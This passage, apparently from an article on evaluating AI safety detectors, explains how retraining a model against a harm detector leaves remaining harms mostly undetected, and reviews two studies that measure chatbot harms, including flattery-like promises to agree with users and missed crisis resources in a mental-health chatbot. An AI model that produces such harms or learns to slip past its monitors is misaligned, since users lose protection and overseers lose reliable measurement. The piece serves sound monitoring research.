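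The solution is to predict whether an output would be harmful if released, instead of whether it did harm. A reviewer can judge a blocked chat reply by reading it. If the developer stops an agent halfway through a run, the remaining actions never happen, so someone has to continue the run in a simulated environment to see what the agent would have done.

Retraining the model on flagged outputs can make harmful outputs rarer but the remaining ones harder to detect. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs per million, and the developer trains the model to avoid the kinds of output the detector flags. If this removes 80 of the 90 detectable harms and none of the other 10, the model produces 20 harmful outputs per million, and the detector catches only half of them. If the detector still flags 1% of harmless outputs, the chance that a flagged output is harmful falls from 0.9%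 to 0.1%.

After training, the remaining harms are mostly ones that the detector misses, so the developer has to test the detector again, preferably with a random audit. A classifier that learns only from reviewed outputs has a related weakness, because harms it ranks low enter its training data only if an audit finds them.

### Two recent validations

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* tests detectors on single responses. The study covers eight behaviors that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions or promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. The Microsoft researchers trained classifiers on 47,062 synthetic responses labeled by language models. One person then labeled 644 of the responses for some of the behaviors, and the researchers kept 30% of these for the final test.

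The best system was a cascade, in which a simple classifier selects suspicious responses and a language model confirms or rejects them. Its precision averaged 86% and its recall 76% over the eight behaviors, compared with 80% and 78% for the language model alone. These results show that a detector can identify risky behavior in single responses. However, the researchers had deliberately included many positive examples in the test, and precision would be lower at the same error rates if the behaviors were rarer.

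The researchers also applied the detectors to conversations from other sources, where people checked only responses that a detector had flagged. In one collection of 177 responses, 97% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 66% for the simple classifier. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the estimates were 76% and 38%, with wide confidence intervals. Nobody labeled a random sample of the unflagged responses, so recall outside the synthetic data is unknown.

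In a sample of 10,066 WildChat responses, the cascade was reported to have flagged 1.5% and the language model alone 0.4%. This is hard to explain, because the cascade flags a response only if the language model also flags it, so apart from random variation it should flag no more than the language model does alone.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) labeled a random sample of whole conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but got no crisis resources from either the chatbot or a separate safety classifier.

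The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judged each one four times and flagged 800. The safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed signs of risk in 80 and found that the chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80, leaving three failures.

This search could find failures only in conversations the judge had flagged, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six showed signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six, along with 5 of the other 594. The judge's measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Its specificity was 99.2%.

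The chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six cases. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, while the search found three. Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures, which they get by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity. That calculation assumes the judge recognizes conversations where the chatbot fails as reliably as it recognizes the others. It may recognize them less reliably, because a user's indirect wording could mislead both the chatbot and the judge.

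The failure rate also describes Ash with its safeguards running, so the study can't show how often the chatbot would fail without the classifier. When the classifier confirms a risk, it shows the user a banner with crisis resources and puts the chatbot under closer monitoring for up to five turns. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their random sample may miss rare failures. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a failure, a sample of 600 would have only about a 6% chance of including one.
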